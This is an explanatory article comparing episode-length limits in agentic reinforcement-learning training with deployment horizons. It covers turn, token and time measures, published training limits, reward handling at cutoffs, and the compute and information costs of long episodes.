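# Agentic reinforcement-learning episode lengths compared with deployment horizons

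## What an agent's episode is and how its length is measured

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to reach a goal. It can read files, run commands or search the web, and each result feeds into its next action. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. One complete attempt is called an episode, or rollout, and developers cap its length. After training, people give the agent work that can last hours or days. The length gap is the length of a deployed run divided by the length of a training episode, both measured in the same unit. For the same two runs, the gap can vary greatly depending on the unit.

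### The agent loop

Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular dynamics simulation takes a skilled person about nine minutes. This is one of the tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* by Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI evaluation nonprofit METR.

An agent on this job starts from a prompt containing general instructions, a list of available tools and the request. The model can only produce text, so it acts on the files by writing tool calls, such as a command that lists the directory. The harness, meaning the software around the model, runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The next calls might open a configuration file, make an edit and then start the simulation. If the simulation crashes with a new error, the harness adds the error message to the prompt and the loop repeats. *Unrolling the Codex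 agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this design for OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where the loop ends once the model stops calling tools and writes a message to the user.

One pass through the loop, a model output plus the environment's response, is called a turn or step. But Bolin uses "turn" for everything between a user's message and the agent's final answer, and points out that one such turn could contain hundreds of tool calls. A report of "20 turns" might therefore mean 20 tool calls or several thousand.

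The prompt grows with every pass, but the model's context window limits its length. The window is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) the model can handle in one query, counting both input and output. When a run outgrows the window, the harness has to shorten the history, usually by replacing it with a summary.

### Attempt, score, update

To train an agent on the repair job, developers need a program that can check whether the simulation now finishes with the right output. In a January note on the limits of its own benchmarks, METR (2026) says that anything a program can grade can also serve as a reinforcement-learning environment.

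The current model then attempts the repair, typically several times from the same starting files. The attempts differ because the model samples its outputs at random. The checker scores each attempt, and in the simplest scheme it gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs, to make the actions in better attempts more likely and those in worse attempts less likely. Suppose two of eight attempts pass, and in both the agent ran the broken simulation before editing anything. The update makes the model more likely to run the simulation first, and to repeat whatever else those two attempts had in common. The cycle then repeats with the updated model and new tasks.

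*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, defines an episode as one complete attempt at a task, from a set starting state to success, failure or time-out. A time-out happens when the attempt reaches the episode limit, a maximum number of turns, tokens or seconds, and the training system cuts it off. Under plain pass/fail scoring, an agent that was one edit away from the fix at the cutoff gets the same zero as an agent that never found the right file.

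Deployment has no exact counterpart to the episode. People usually observe a session instead, which is a continuous stretch of interaction between a user and an agent. Chen and colleagues note that a session may contain no episodes, one or many, and that an episode may span several sessions. A ten-hour session, for example, could be one ten-hour attempt at a hard task or forty unrelated small tasks.

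### Why length might matter

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's behavior in the states that come up during training. The state of a run is everything that affects the next action: the text in the model's context and the condition of the files and programs it has been working on. If episodes are limited to 50 turns, training never produces a state from turn 300, when the context may be full of old error messages and the agent may have rewritten the same file four times. The model may still act well there, because behavior learned in the first 50 turns can carry over, but training has never rewarded or penalized its actions in that state.

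*Reasoning Cache* (2026) makes this argument for a simpler case, models that reason at length in text without using tools. In the paper's account, only attempts that finish within the training length earn a positive reward, so training pushes the model to stop near that length even when a later problem needs more. If the model does continue past that length, it is working from a kind of text that training never covered. This argument is the motivation for a new method, not a measurement on tool-using agents.

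Direct evidence on agents is more mixed than the argument. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares command-line agents trained on recorded runs of different lengths. Agents trained on short runs tended to quit too early. Those trained on runs of intermediate length were usefully persistent, while those trained on very long runs kept acting after there was nothing left to do.

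Late states look different from early ones. According to *No Time Like the Present* (2026), agents in long episodes often return to places they have already explored and repeat actions that have already failed. Successful runs keep introducing new content, whereas in failed runs repetition rises early and stays high. Unfamiliar length may explain this, but so may task difficulty, since a hard task will produce long, failed runs whatever the training length was. Comparing runs on the same task only partly solves this problem. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did so for eight models on 500 real software issues, and found that an agent's more expensive runs at a problem contained more repeated viewing and editing of the same files. The repetition could be either a result of the run's length or a cause of it.

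### Turns, tokens and run time

Turns are the easiest unit to count and the closest to the sequence of decisions that reinforcement learning works on, but they vary widely in size. One turn may list a directory in a fraction of a second, and the next may start a test suite that takes an hour and returns thousands of lines.

Tokens look more uniform, but people use the word for three different counts:

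- tokens generated, which the model writes itself, including any hidden reasoning;
- tokens in context, which the model has before it at a given moment;
- cumulative tokens, which add up everything the model reads and writes over the run, counting a piece of text again each time the model rereads it.

In a hypothetical run of 100 turns, each turn adds 1,200 tokens, of which the model writes 300 and the tools return 900. Excluding the opening prompt, the context holds 120,000 tokens by the end, and the model has generated 30,000 of them. The cumulative count adds up the whole history at every turn, including that turn's own tokens: 1,200 for the first turn, 2,400 for the second, and so on up to 120,000 for the last. After n turns the sum is 1,200 × n(n + 1)/2, which is 6.06 million for 100 turns.

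| Turns | Tokens in context at the end | Cumulative tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 100 | 120,000 | 6.06 million |
| 200 | 240,000 | 24.1 million |
| 1,290 | 1.55 million | about 1 billion |

Context grows in proportion to the number of turns, but cumulative tokens grow roughly with the square of that number, so doubling the turns about quadruples the tokens. *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026) gives the same quadratic rule for a single agent that reprocesses its history at every step, and contrasts it with a system that splits the work among several shorter histories. If the 100 turns were split into ten stretches of ten, each starting from an empty history, the total would fall from 6.06 million tokens to 660,000, though in practice each stretch would also need some notes on what came before. The cumulative count therefore depends on the harness as well as the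 work.

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Stateless Language Agents*, ran automated research systems on budgets of up to one billion cumulative tokens. A billion is about 8,300 times the 120,000 tokens in context in the worked example, but only 165 times its 6.06 million cumulative tokens. The first ratio means little because it compares cumulative tokens with tokens in context. The difference in turns is smaller still. A single unbroken history growing by 1,200 tokens a turn would pass a billion cumulative tokens after about 1,290 turns, 13 times as many as in the example, if a model had a 1.55-million-token window to hold it. Zhang and colleagues' system instead runs several agents in parallel and gives each trial a fresh context, so its total is a sum over many short histories.

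Model providers avoid most of the repeated computation through caching. The server keeps its intermediate results from the previous query and reuses them if the new prompt begins with exactly the same text. Bolin writes that with this reuse, the computation grows linearly over a conversation instead of quadratically. Caching doesn't reduce the token count, because the model still conditions on all of that text at every turn. In the worked example, 5.94 million of the 6.06 million tokens, or 98%, are text that the model has already processed. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of four coding agents repairing bugs that need edits in several places, cached text made up 96% of all input. Cached text still costs money, and Bai and colleagues found that input tokens dominated the bill even with caching.

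Many papers report only generated tokens. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026), a comparison of coding agents across programming languages, justifies this by arguing that on a good platform, processing input costs far less than generating output. That is reasonable for a study of cost, but it leaves out a lot in a study of length, since the same run can have 30,000 generated tokens and 6.06 million cumulative tokens.

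The token counts don't measure progress, either. Zhang and colleagues examined one run of CORAL, an earlier research system, in which the last improvement came at 231 million tokens but the run continued to a billion. Of the run's final 1,500 sessions, 98% contained no tool calls.

Users notice run time, and companies tend to advertise it. Zhang and colleagues decided against using it to measure length because it combines the model's speed, the time that tests and evaluations take, and delays elsewhere in the system. Run time also depends on how many agents work in parallel. In their experiments, going from one worker agent to 15 cut it by a factor of about seven. A faster chip would also shorten a run without reducing the number of decisions in it.

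### Human-equivalent time

The fourth measure is how long a person would need to do the task, regardless of how the agent behaves. METR's time horizon is based on this measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in working time for a skilled human, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time.

Kwa and colleagues first collected the human times. They drew on more than 800 timed attempts, 2,529 hours in all, by professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and gave each task the geometric mean of its successful attempts. For 21 of the tasks they had no timings and relied on researchers' estimates. They then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve for its chance of success:

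p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, σ is the logistic function 1/(1 + e^−x), and h and β are fitted for each agent. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon is roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.86 with natural logarithms. At that slope, an agent would succeed on about 36% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon and about 12% of tasks ten times as long.

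The 50% success rate is an average over tasks, and the rate on any one task can be very different. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's time horizon measures how difficult a task is. METR explicitly rejects the common reading of a two-hour horizon as two hours of independent work by the agent, and says agents are "typically several times faster than humans on tasks they complete successfully". They often write code in one go where a person would revise it, and they have less to look up. METR doesn't publish exact run times because they vary too much with the company serving the model and with the agent's setup. The nine-minute repair would still be a nine-minute task whether an agent took one minute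 or thirty.

A series of separate short tasks does not count as one long task. METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could divide them up and finish in an hour. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where every fix exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that works through a queue of small tickets for three days has a long run time but may never have attempted a long task.

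Human time is a rough measure of task length. On a set of METR's code fixes, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Horizons differ even more between fields of work, and METR's January note gives horizons for visual computer use that are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Equal ratios of human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going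 from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The longest tasks also have the fewest human timings. This matters more now that METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

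The time a task takes a human also only roughly predicts how many tokens an agent will use. Bai and colleagues compared experts' estimates of how long each of 500 software issues would take a developer with the tokens that agents used. The two rankings agreed only modestly (a Kendall correlation of 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). Of the issues that experts put at over an hour, 11.1% took fewer tokens than the average issue in the under-15-minute group. Token use also varied between models, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 using on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5 on the same issues. An agent with an eight-hour time horizon may therefore finish an eight-hour task in no more turns or tokens than its training episodes took, or it may need many times more.

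## How long training episodes are

Most published training runs for tool-using agents cap episodes at 40 to 150 turns and 32,000 to 131,000 tokens. Few have a time limit, and the longest limit is an hour. The models are small by current standards, mostly 9 to 72 billion parameters. The big exception is Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters and was trained with contexts of up to a million tokens.

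### App and coding agents in 2025

AppWorld is a simulated environment with nine consumer apps, including email, payments, music and shopping. In *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Interactive LLM Agents*, Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to do tasks there by writing short pieces of Python. To repay two friends for a trip, for example, the agent searches the user's text messages for the amounts, works out a third of a hotel bill and sends the money through the payment app. Each turn is one piece of code and its output, and training stopped every attempt at 40 turns. The paper's title suggests that this counted as long-horizon work in early 2025. The paper also says a task can take up to 32,000 tokens, but this describes the tasks and is not a training setting.

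Most other runs that year trained agents on software issues. The agent gets a bug report and a copy of the code repository, edits the code, and submits a patch. The project's tests determine the reward.

In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on such issues in two stages. The first stage allowed 40 turns and a context of 65,000 tokens. When progress began to level off, they doubled both limits, to 80 turns and 131,000 tokens. They also limited task size by keeping only issues whose known fix touched at most seven files and fewer than 500 lines.

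After the switch, the agent took more turns on average and submitted a finished patch more often. Its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real issues, rose from 35.7% to 39.0%. Longer episodes alone may not explain this gain, because the second stage also used harder tasks, larger batches and a longer context at evaluation. On two sets of newer issues, the agent's success rate barely changed (36.5% to 35.0% on one, 31.2% to 31.7% on the other).

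Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter coding agent trained on 4,500 issues for six days on 64 GPUs. Each training attempt could generate for up to 20 minutes. Steps and context length were also capped during training, but *DeepSWE* gives figures only for its evaluation settings, which were 100 steps and 64,000 tokens.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SKYRL-AGENT*, used about the same number of issues from the same collection, with the same starting model. Their limits were 50 turns and 32,000 tokens. They are also among the few to report actual episode lengths, which averaged 18 turns at the start of training and 25 later.

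### Longer limits in 2026

By 2026, 100 turns was an ordinary setting in at least one open-source training framework. Uni-Agent's documentation, *RL Training*, lists three runs with models of 9 and 30 billion parameters, all with 100 turns and a 128K context window.

The most detailed settings come from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MACO-RL*, a method for training one 27-billion-parameter model on several kinds of task at once. There are four kinds:

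- fixing software issues;
- adding new features to existing software, working from a written specification;
- terminal work, such as building a data pipeline and leaving a server running;
- office tasks that involve email, calendars and documents.

The first three allowed 150 turns and an hour of run time, with a token limit of 128K in the first stage of training and 96K after that. Office tasks began with the same limits, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues cut them to 50 turns and 64K tokens partway through the first stage.

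Coding and terminal tasks also have a second, shorter time limit. The system runs eight attempts at each task, and once 80% of them (in practice, seven) have finished, it stops the last one if it reaches 2,400 seconds. An agent therefore has either 40 or 60 minutes, depending on how quickly the other attempts at the same task finish.

Three other runs train on episodes that span multiple contexts, which makes a single token limit harder to state. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (2025), the agent can delegate parts of its work to up to ten branches. Each context holds at most 32,768 tokens, so an episode could in theory reach 327,680. *MEMENTO* (2026) allows three segments per episode, each with a 4K prompt and 12K of output, for a total of about 36K output tokens if every segment gets its full allowance. *ContextPilot* (2026) splits each attempt into at most eight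 snapshots for training, with inputs of up to 30K tokens and outputs of up to 2K.

The figures for Kimi K3 come from *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's newsletter account of Moonshot's technical report.

| Date | Source | Tasks | Turn limit | Token limit | Time limit | Average reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feb 2025 | Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | Errands in simulated apps | 40 | – (tasks take up to 32K) | – | – |
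| Jul 2025 | Together AI | Software issues | – | – | 20 minutes of generation | – |
| Aug 2025 | Golubev and colleagues | Software issues | 40, then 80 | 65K, then 131K | – | – |
| Oct 2025 | *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* | Web research and coding | – | 32,768 per context, 327,680 in all | – | – |
| Nov 2025 | Cao and colleagues | Software issues | 50 | 32K | – | 18 turns, later 25 |
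| 2026 | Uni-Agent | Software issues | 100 | 128K | – | – |
| Jul 2026 | codepointer, on Kimi K3 | General, agentic and coding | – | 1M context, plus a budget for each problem | – | – |
| Aug 2026 | *ContextPilot* | Long documents and web search | 60 (possibly only after training) | 30K in and 2K out, up to 8 snapshots | – | – |
| Nov 2026 | *MEMENTO* | Question answering | – | 4K in and 12K out, up to 3 segments | – | – |
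| Nov 2026 | Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Software issues, new features, terminal work | 150 | 128K, then 96K | 60 minutes, 40 for stragglers | 16 to 111 turns, by task |
| Nov 2026 | Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Office tasks | 150, then 50 | 128K, then 64K | 60 minutes | 8 turns |

For most of the coding agents, the limit in the token column is a context length, which includes tool output. None of the column's figures is a cumulative count of the tokens processed at each turn, which would be several million for an episode that fills a 128K window over 100 turns.

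### Training limits and evaluation limits

Several of these papers use higher limits on episode length in evaluation than in training. Readers can easily mistake the evaluation limit for the training limit, especially when the evaluation settings are in the main text and the training settings are in an appendix.

| Source | Turns, training | Turns, evaluation | Tokens, training | Tokens, evaluation |
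| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues | 40 | 50 | – | – |
| Cao and colleagues | 50 | 100 | 32K | 40K |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, software issues | 150 | 300 | 96K | 240K |

MACO-RL's software evaluation allows 300 turns and 240K tokens, which are 2 and 2.5 times the training limits. The time limit also doubles, from one hour in training to two in evaluation. In the terminal evaluation, an attempt can run for three hours with no limit on turns, and the harness may summarize the history when the context fills up, which it never does in training.

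*MACO-RL* has a third set of limits. Before training, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ran each coding and terminal task eight times to measure its difficulty, and limited those attempts to 90 minutes.

Some evaluations allow the agent no more than it had in training. Claw-Eval, one of the office benchmarks in the same paper, allows 8 to 40 turns and 2 to 15 minutes, depending on the task, which is less than the agent had in training. Golubev and colleagues tested their final model with the same 131K context it had in the second stage, and Uni-Agent gives one pair of limits for both training and validation.

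*ContextPilot* mentions a budget of 60 turns or 60 tool calls right after its settings for running the finished model, but it is unclear whether training used the same budget.

The largest difference in this group is in a side experiment where Cao and colleagues trained a small agent to read a long text in chunks of up to 4K tokens while keeping a running summary. The texts were at most 28K tokens long in training and up to 112K in evaluation, four times as long. This is possible because the agent sees only one chunk and its own summary at a time, so a longer text adds rounds without lengthening the prompt.

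### What happens to an episode at the limit

The same limit can have quite different effects, depending on what the training algorithm does with the attempts that run into it.

Together AI and Cao and colleagues both leave such attempts out of the weight update. Cao and colleagues wanted to avoid teaching the model that taking many actions is bad in itself. Together AI was concerned that an agent may find the right fix in its first ten steps and then edit random files. If the tests still pass, training rewards the random edits too. Together AI's filter removes these cases by leaving out every attempt that the agent didn't submit itself. In a comparison with a 14-billion-parameter model, the filter prevented or delayed a collapse in the reward.

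Golubev and colleagues argue that this filter should be used with caution. In their runs the overlong attempts were often ones in which the agent was stuck in a loop. If training ignores those attempts, the model never pays a price for looping, and may do it more. They kept these attempts in and added a penalty for length:

reward = pass − (n − 10) / (T − 10), for n ≥ 10

Here pass is 1 if the tests succeed and 0 otherwise, n is the number of turns in the attempt, and T is the turn limit. Attempts shorter than ten turns have no penalty. In the first stage, with T = 40, a fix that took 25 turns earned 1 − 15/30 = 0.5. A fix that took all 40 turns earned 0, the same as an attempt that gave up within nine turns. In the second stage, with T = 80, the same 40-turn fix earned 1 − 30/70 ≈ 0.57.

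Doubling the limit therefore let the agent continue past turn 40 and reduced the penalty for each turn after the tenth. The smaller penalty may matter as much as the higher limit, since it also applies to attempts that end well before the limit. The model could still learn from an 80-turn success, because a long success scored better than an equally long failure and the algorithm compares attempts at the same task with each other. But from turn 10 onward, the penalty encouraged the model to finish early.

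When a coding or terminal attempt runs out of turns, tokens or time, *MACO-RL* tests the agent's work so far and gives it 80% of the score it would otherwise earn. An agent that had already fixed the bug and was only double-checking would get 0.8. Office tasks get zero in the same situation, because Zhang, Zhou and colleagues think that such tasks rarely need long interaction and that an overrun often means the agent is repeating itself.

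In all four runs, an agent gains nothing by using its full allowance. A 150-turn limit allows episodes that long, but training does not push the agent toward them.

### How long episodes are on average

Most episodes end well before the limit. Cao and colleagues report 25 turns, half of the 50 they allowed. *MACO-RL* has the best data on this, with averages for each kind of task near the start of a training run (updates 1 to 20) and near the end of the period it tracks (updates 180 to 200).

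| Task | Average turns, early | Average turns, late | Turn limit | Average tokens, early | Average tokens, late | Token limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Office tasks | 6.7 | 8.4 | 50 | 32,600 | 36,200 | 65,536 |
| Terminal work | 14.9 | 16.1 | 150 | 28,400 | 36,500 | 98,304 |
| Software issues | 46.6 | 62.3 | 150 | 54,800 | 74,900 | 98,304 |
| New features | 77.4 | 110.7 | 150 | 84,900 | 80,600 | 98,304 |

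The last three rows have the same limits, but their late averages range from 16 to 111 turns. Saying this agent trained on 150-turn episodes would overstate the typical length by a factor of 1.4 for new features, 2.4 for software issues and 9 for terminal work.

The token limit also seems to matter more than the turn limit. Late in training, an episode on a software issue used about 1,200 tokens per turn. At that rate, it would reach its limit of 98,304 tokens after about 82 turns, well before its limit of 150 turns. The same calculation gives about 135 turns for new features, 43 for terminal work, and 15 for office tasks, which have a limit of 50 turns. These estimates assume that the logged lengths and the limits count the same tokens. The logged lengths do appear to include tool output, since the model wrote only about 41,000 of the 74,900 tokens in an average software episode.

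These averages reveal little about the spread of episode lengths. Ten episodes of 60 turns have the same mean as nine of 50 and one of 150, but only the second group contains anything from turn 150. For new features, if an episode can use at most 98,304 tokens and the mean is 80,600, no more than 36% of episodes can have used less than half the limit, and many probably reached it. For terminal work, we can infer almost nothing about the longest episodes from the average.

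Two features of the training system affect these averages. The system favors tasks that the agent solves only occasionally, so the rise in turns on software issues may partly reflect harder tasks and not just a more persistent agent. It also discards all unfinished attempts each time it sends updated weights to the machines that run the agent, which happens after every second update. A 50-minute attempt is more likely to be discarded than a 5-minute one, so long episodes are probably rarer in the training data than among the attempts the agent started.

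Episode length also depends on how much help the agent gets. *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model* (2026), a paper on training coding agents together with their tools, describes an experiment in which the prompt included hints that nearly gave away the answer. Attempts used 40.8% fewer tokens on average than in ordinary training, because the agent could skip the search for the faulty code and much of the work of deciding how to change it. The agent succeeded more often during training but did worse than the ordinarily trained agent once the hints were removed. According to the paper, this was because the short episodes left out steps that the agent later had to carry out alone.

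### What is known about the strongest models

Kimi K3, from a large developer, has a million-token context, about eight times the 128K of Uni-Agent and ten times the 96K of *MACO-RL*, two smaller runs from the same year. According to codepointer, attempts vary widely in length at this scale, and one that is still running when enough others have finished can pause and continue in the next round of training.

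One context can hold at most a million tokens, and the actual allowance may be smaller. Moonshot gives each problem its own token budget, and an attempt that exceeds it receives a reward of −1. Training starts with the largest budget and then lowers it, which produces versions of the model that spend less effort on a problem. Codepointer's account doesn't include the sizes of these budgets or any limit on turns or run time.

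K3 also has no single training length, because the released model draws on nine others. Moonshot first trained one model for each combination of three domains (general, agentic and coding) and three levels of effort. It then trained a final model on that model's own attempts, rewarding each token for agreement with whichever of the nine matched the task. The final model may have learned part of its behavior on long problems from one of the nine that had a much larger budget than the final model's low-effort setting. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues list DeepSeek, GLM-5 and MiMo as other recent projects that train specialists and then merge them, so several of the leading open-weight models probably have no single training length either.

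*Kimi Researcher*, which describes an older Moonshot AI agent, explains that a research agent that keeps every document it finds can overflow its context within 10 iterations, or turns. Moonshot let the model discard documents it no longer needed, which extended some single training attempts to more than 50 iterations. That figure is neither a limit nor an average. In an early test, a model trained with this method used 30% more iterations than one trained without it.

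None of the runs described above produced a model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Cursor, so the runs' limits are not evidence of what those companies use. K3 makes it plausible that other large developers also train with contexts of around a million tokens, but one model is weak evidence. Comparing such a company's training with its deployed agents would also require knowing the limits on turns and run time, whether a training episode can continue after the harness has summarized its history, and how many episodes come close to the limits.

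A model's advertised context window and the limit its developer sets in benchmark runs are poor substitutes for the length of its training episodes, though they are easier to find. The context window could be much longer or much shorter than the training episodes. For *MACO-RL*'s software issues, where the training and benchmark limits are both public, the benchmark limit was 2.5 times the training limit in tokens and more than three times the number of tokens the average training episode used.

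## What keeps training episodes short

A longer episode delays the next update, takes up more GPU memory and still ends in a single score. Developers can ease all of these problems, but every remedy has a drawback. Asynchronous training, the most common remedy, trains the model on attempts made by an out-of-date version of it.

### Waiting for the slowest episode

In synchronous training, no new episodes start until the system has scored the whole batch and updated the weights, so each update waits for the slowest episode in its batch. If training lasts time T and the slowest episode in each batch takes time L, the run can make at most T / L updates.

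| Slowest episode | Most updates in 30 days | Shortest time for 200 updates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 hour | 720 | 8.3 days |
| 1 day | 30 | 200 days |
| 11 days | 2 | 6 years |

The real numbers would be worse, because the table leaves out the time for scoring attempts and updating the model. Adding GPUs allows more attempts at once but doesn't make each attempt faster, because every turn needs the result of the previous one. Only a faster model or a faster environment reduces the time an attempt takes.

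How much this matters depends on how many updates a run needs, and some runs need far fewer than 200. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a web research agent with 25 rounds of attempts, and *QwenGyre* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) improved Alibaba's largest Qwen model in 48 updates. If updates are synchronous, 48 of them would take 48 days with one-day episodes, which is slow but possible, and almost a year and a half with eleven-day episodes.

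QwenGyre is also an exception to the one-hour ceiling on the runs described earlier. In its longest tasks, the agent builds a whole software repository from a written description. With a 122-billion-parameter model, attempts averaged 1.93 hours, and the slowest of the 16 attempts at each task averaged 2.96 hours. With the 2.4-trillion-parameter model, 61% of tasks had at least one attempt of four hours or more.

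The spread can be much wider than that. *WAR* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which the longest response in a batch was tens of times as long as the median. The GPUs that finish early then sit idle.

Some of the delay comes from the environment rather than the agent's work. In *ROLLART*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues timed the training of an 8-billion-parameter coding agent. A normal training step took 366 seconds, with 54% spent generating text and 15% starting environments. When an environment failed, the average step rose to 513 seconds, and starting environments took 78% of the time spent on attempts. This happened about once every ten steps in their production system.

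### Memory

The intermediate results that a server caches take up GPU memory. For each token in the context, every attention layer of the model stores a set of numbers called keys and values, and the whole store is the KV cache. Its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens in context

A hypothetical model with 64 layers, 8 key-value heads of size 128 and 2 bytes per number needs about 262,000 bytes of key-value cache for each token. A 32K context takes 8.6 GB, a 128K context takes 34 GB, and a million tokens take 262 GB. An 80 GB GPU could hold nine 32K contexts but only two 128K contexts, before counting the model's weights.

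Smaller batches waste computing power because each pass through the weights produces tokens for fewer attempts. Xu and colleagues also describe servers running out of memory, since an attempt's cache can start small and grow to tens of gigabytes. The server then has to interrupt some attempts and later recompute their caches from the text.

Memory limits the length of the context but not the length of the whole run. If the harness summarizes the history when the context window fills up, as QwenGyre's does during training, the agent can continue without needing more memory.

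### One score for hundreds of turns

Many developers train agents with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, attempt i gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

A positive advantage makes the attempt's actions more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58.

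Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage. Suppose that in a successful 300-turn attempt, the agent found the bug at turn 40, read irrelevant files at turn 90, and at turn 200 broke something it later repaired. All of these turns get +1.73. These errors in credit tend to cancel over many attempts, since agents also read irrelevant files in attempts that fail. But longer episodes add more noise and leave fewer attempts to average it over.

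The model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, because all the advantages are zero. If the model solves a task 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. At 1%, the figure is 92%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that DAPO, a common method, replaces such groups with new ones. This is practical when an attempt takes a minute, but much less so when it takes a day.

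*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Ren, Yang et al., 2026) trained a critic, a model that predicts the final score from any point in an attempt, and applied it to 2,048 attempts by a search agent. In the median attempt, differences between turns accounted for 89.5% of the variation in the critic's predictions. This suggests that an attempt's prospects change mostly from one turn to the next, which a single advantage shared across turns does not capture. However, the result relies on the critic's estimates, and the attempts averaged only about eight turns.

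### Toby Ord's information argument

In Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compares how much information a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, and Ord estimates that each token supplies at most 16 bits early in training and about 3 bits later. A pass/fail episode supplies at most one bit, however long it is, so the maximum is 0.0001 bits per token for an episode of 10,000 tokens and 0.000001 for an episode of a million. Ord chose a million as a reasonable guess for OpenAI's o3 model on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half.

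One bit is the best case. Dwarkesh, in *bits per sample*, points out that the amount depends on the pass rate p:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass/fail result gives an average of 1 bit of information at a pass rate of 50%, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%. Long tasks that the model rarely completes are therefore inefficient to train on, because each attempt uses more tokens and yields less information.

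In QwenGyre, the scores used for training contained little information in total. Each of the 48 updates used 32 tasks with 16 attempts per task, for 24,576 attempts in all. At about 700,000 tokens per attempt, that is some 17 billion tokens. If every attempt had been scored only as a pass or a fail, the scores would have contained at most 3 kilobytes of information. The real scores could give partial credit, so they may have contained somewhat more. The model's result on a benchmark of repository building still rose from 52.5% to 58.5%.

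Beren (2026), in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, addresses the same puzzle, that reinforcement learning often produces large gains within ten updates, which pretraining could never do. Beren argues that the few bits from reinforcement learning are all about succeeding at the task. Most of what a model learns from predicting text, such as the exact wording of a sentence, has little to do with success and drowns out the useful part. As evidence, Beren notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts gives it a signal on every token but works less well than reinforcement learning. Dwarkesh also grants that the bits from reinforcement learning are more valuable. Ord's earlier essay makes part of this argument, describing the calculation as an upper limit on what a model can learn and noting that some information is worth much more than other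 information.

This reply explains why reinforcement learning works, but it gives little reason to prefer long episodes to short ones. The score on a 10,000-token episode is as relevant to its task as the score on a million-token episode is to its own, and the shorter episode uses a hundredth of the tokens. To justify the extra tokens, long episodes would have to teach something that short ones can't, such as how to recover from a mistake made hours earlier. Neither Ord nor Beren measures whether they do.

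Beren also accepts that reinforcement learning can change a model only slightly from its starting point. The model must already succeed fairly often, so developers first train it on text that resembles the target behavior. For day-long tasks, they would need examples of day-long work.

### Asynchronous training

Developers train most agents asynchronously because agents' attempts vary so much in length, according to Wolfe's *Agentic RL*. Some GPUs keep generating attempts while others update the model, so an update doesn't have to wait for the slowest attempt. But by the time a long attempt is finished, the model has changed, and the attempt is stale, meaning it shows what an older version of the model would do.

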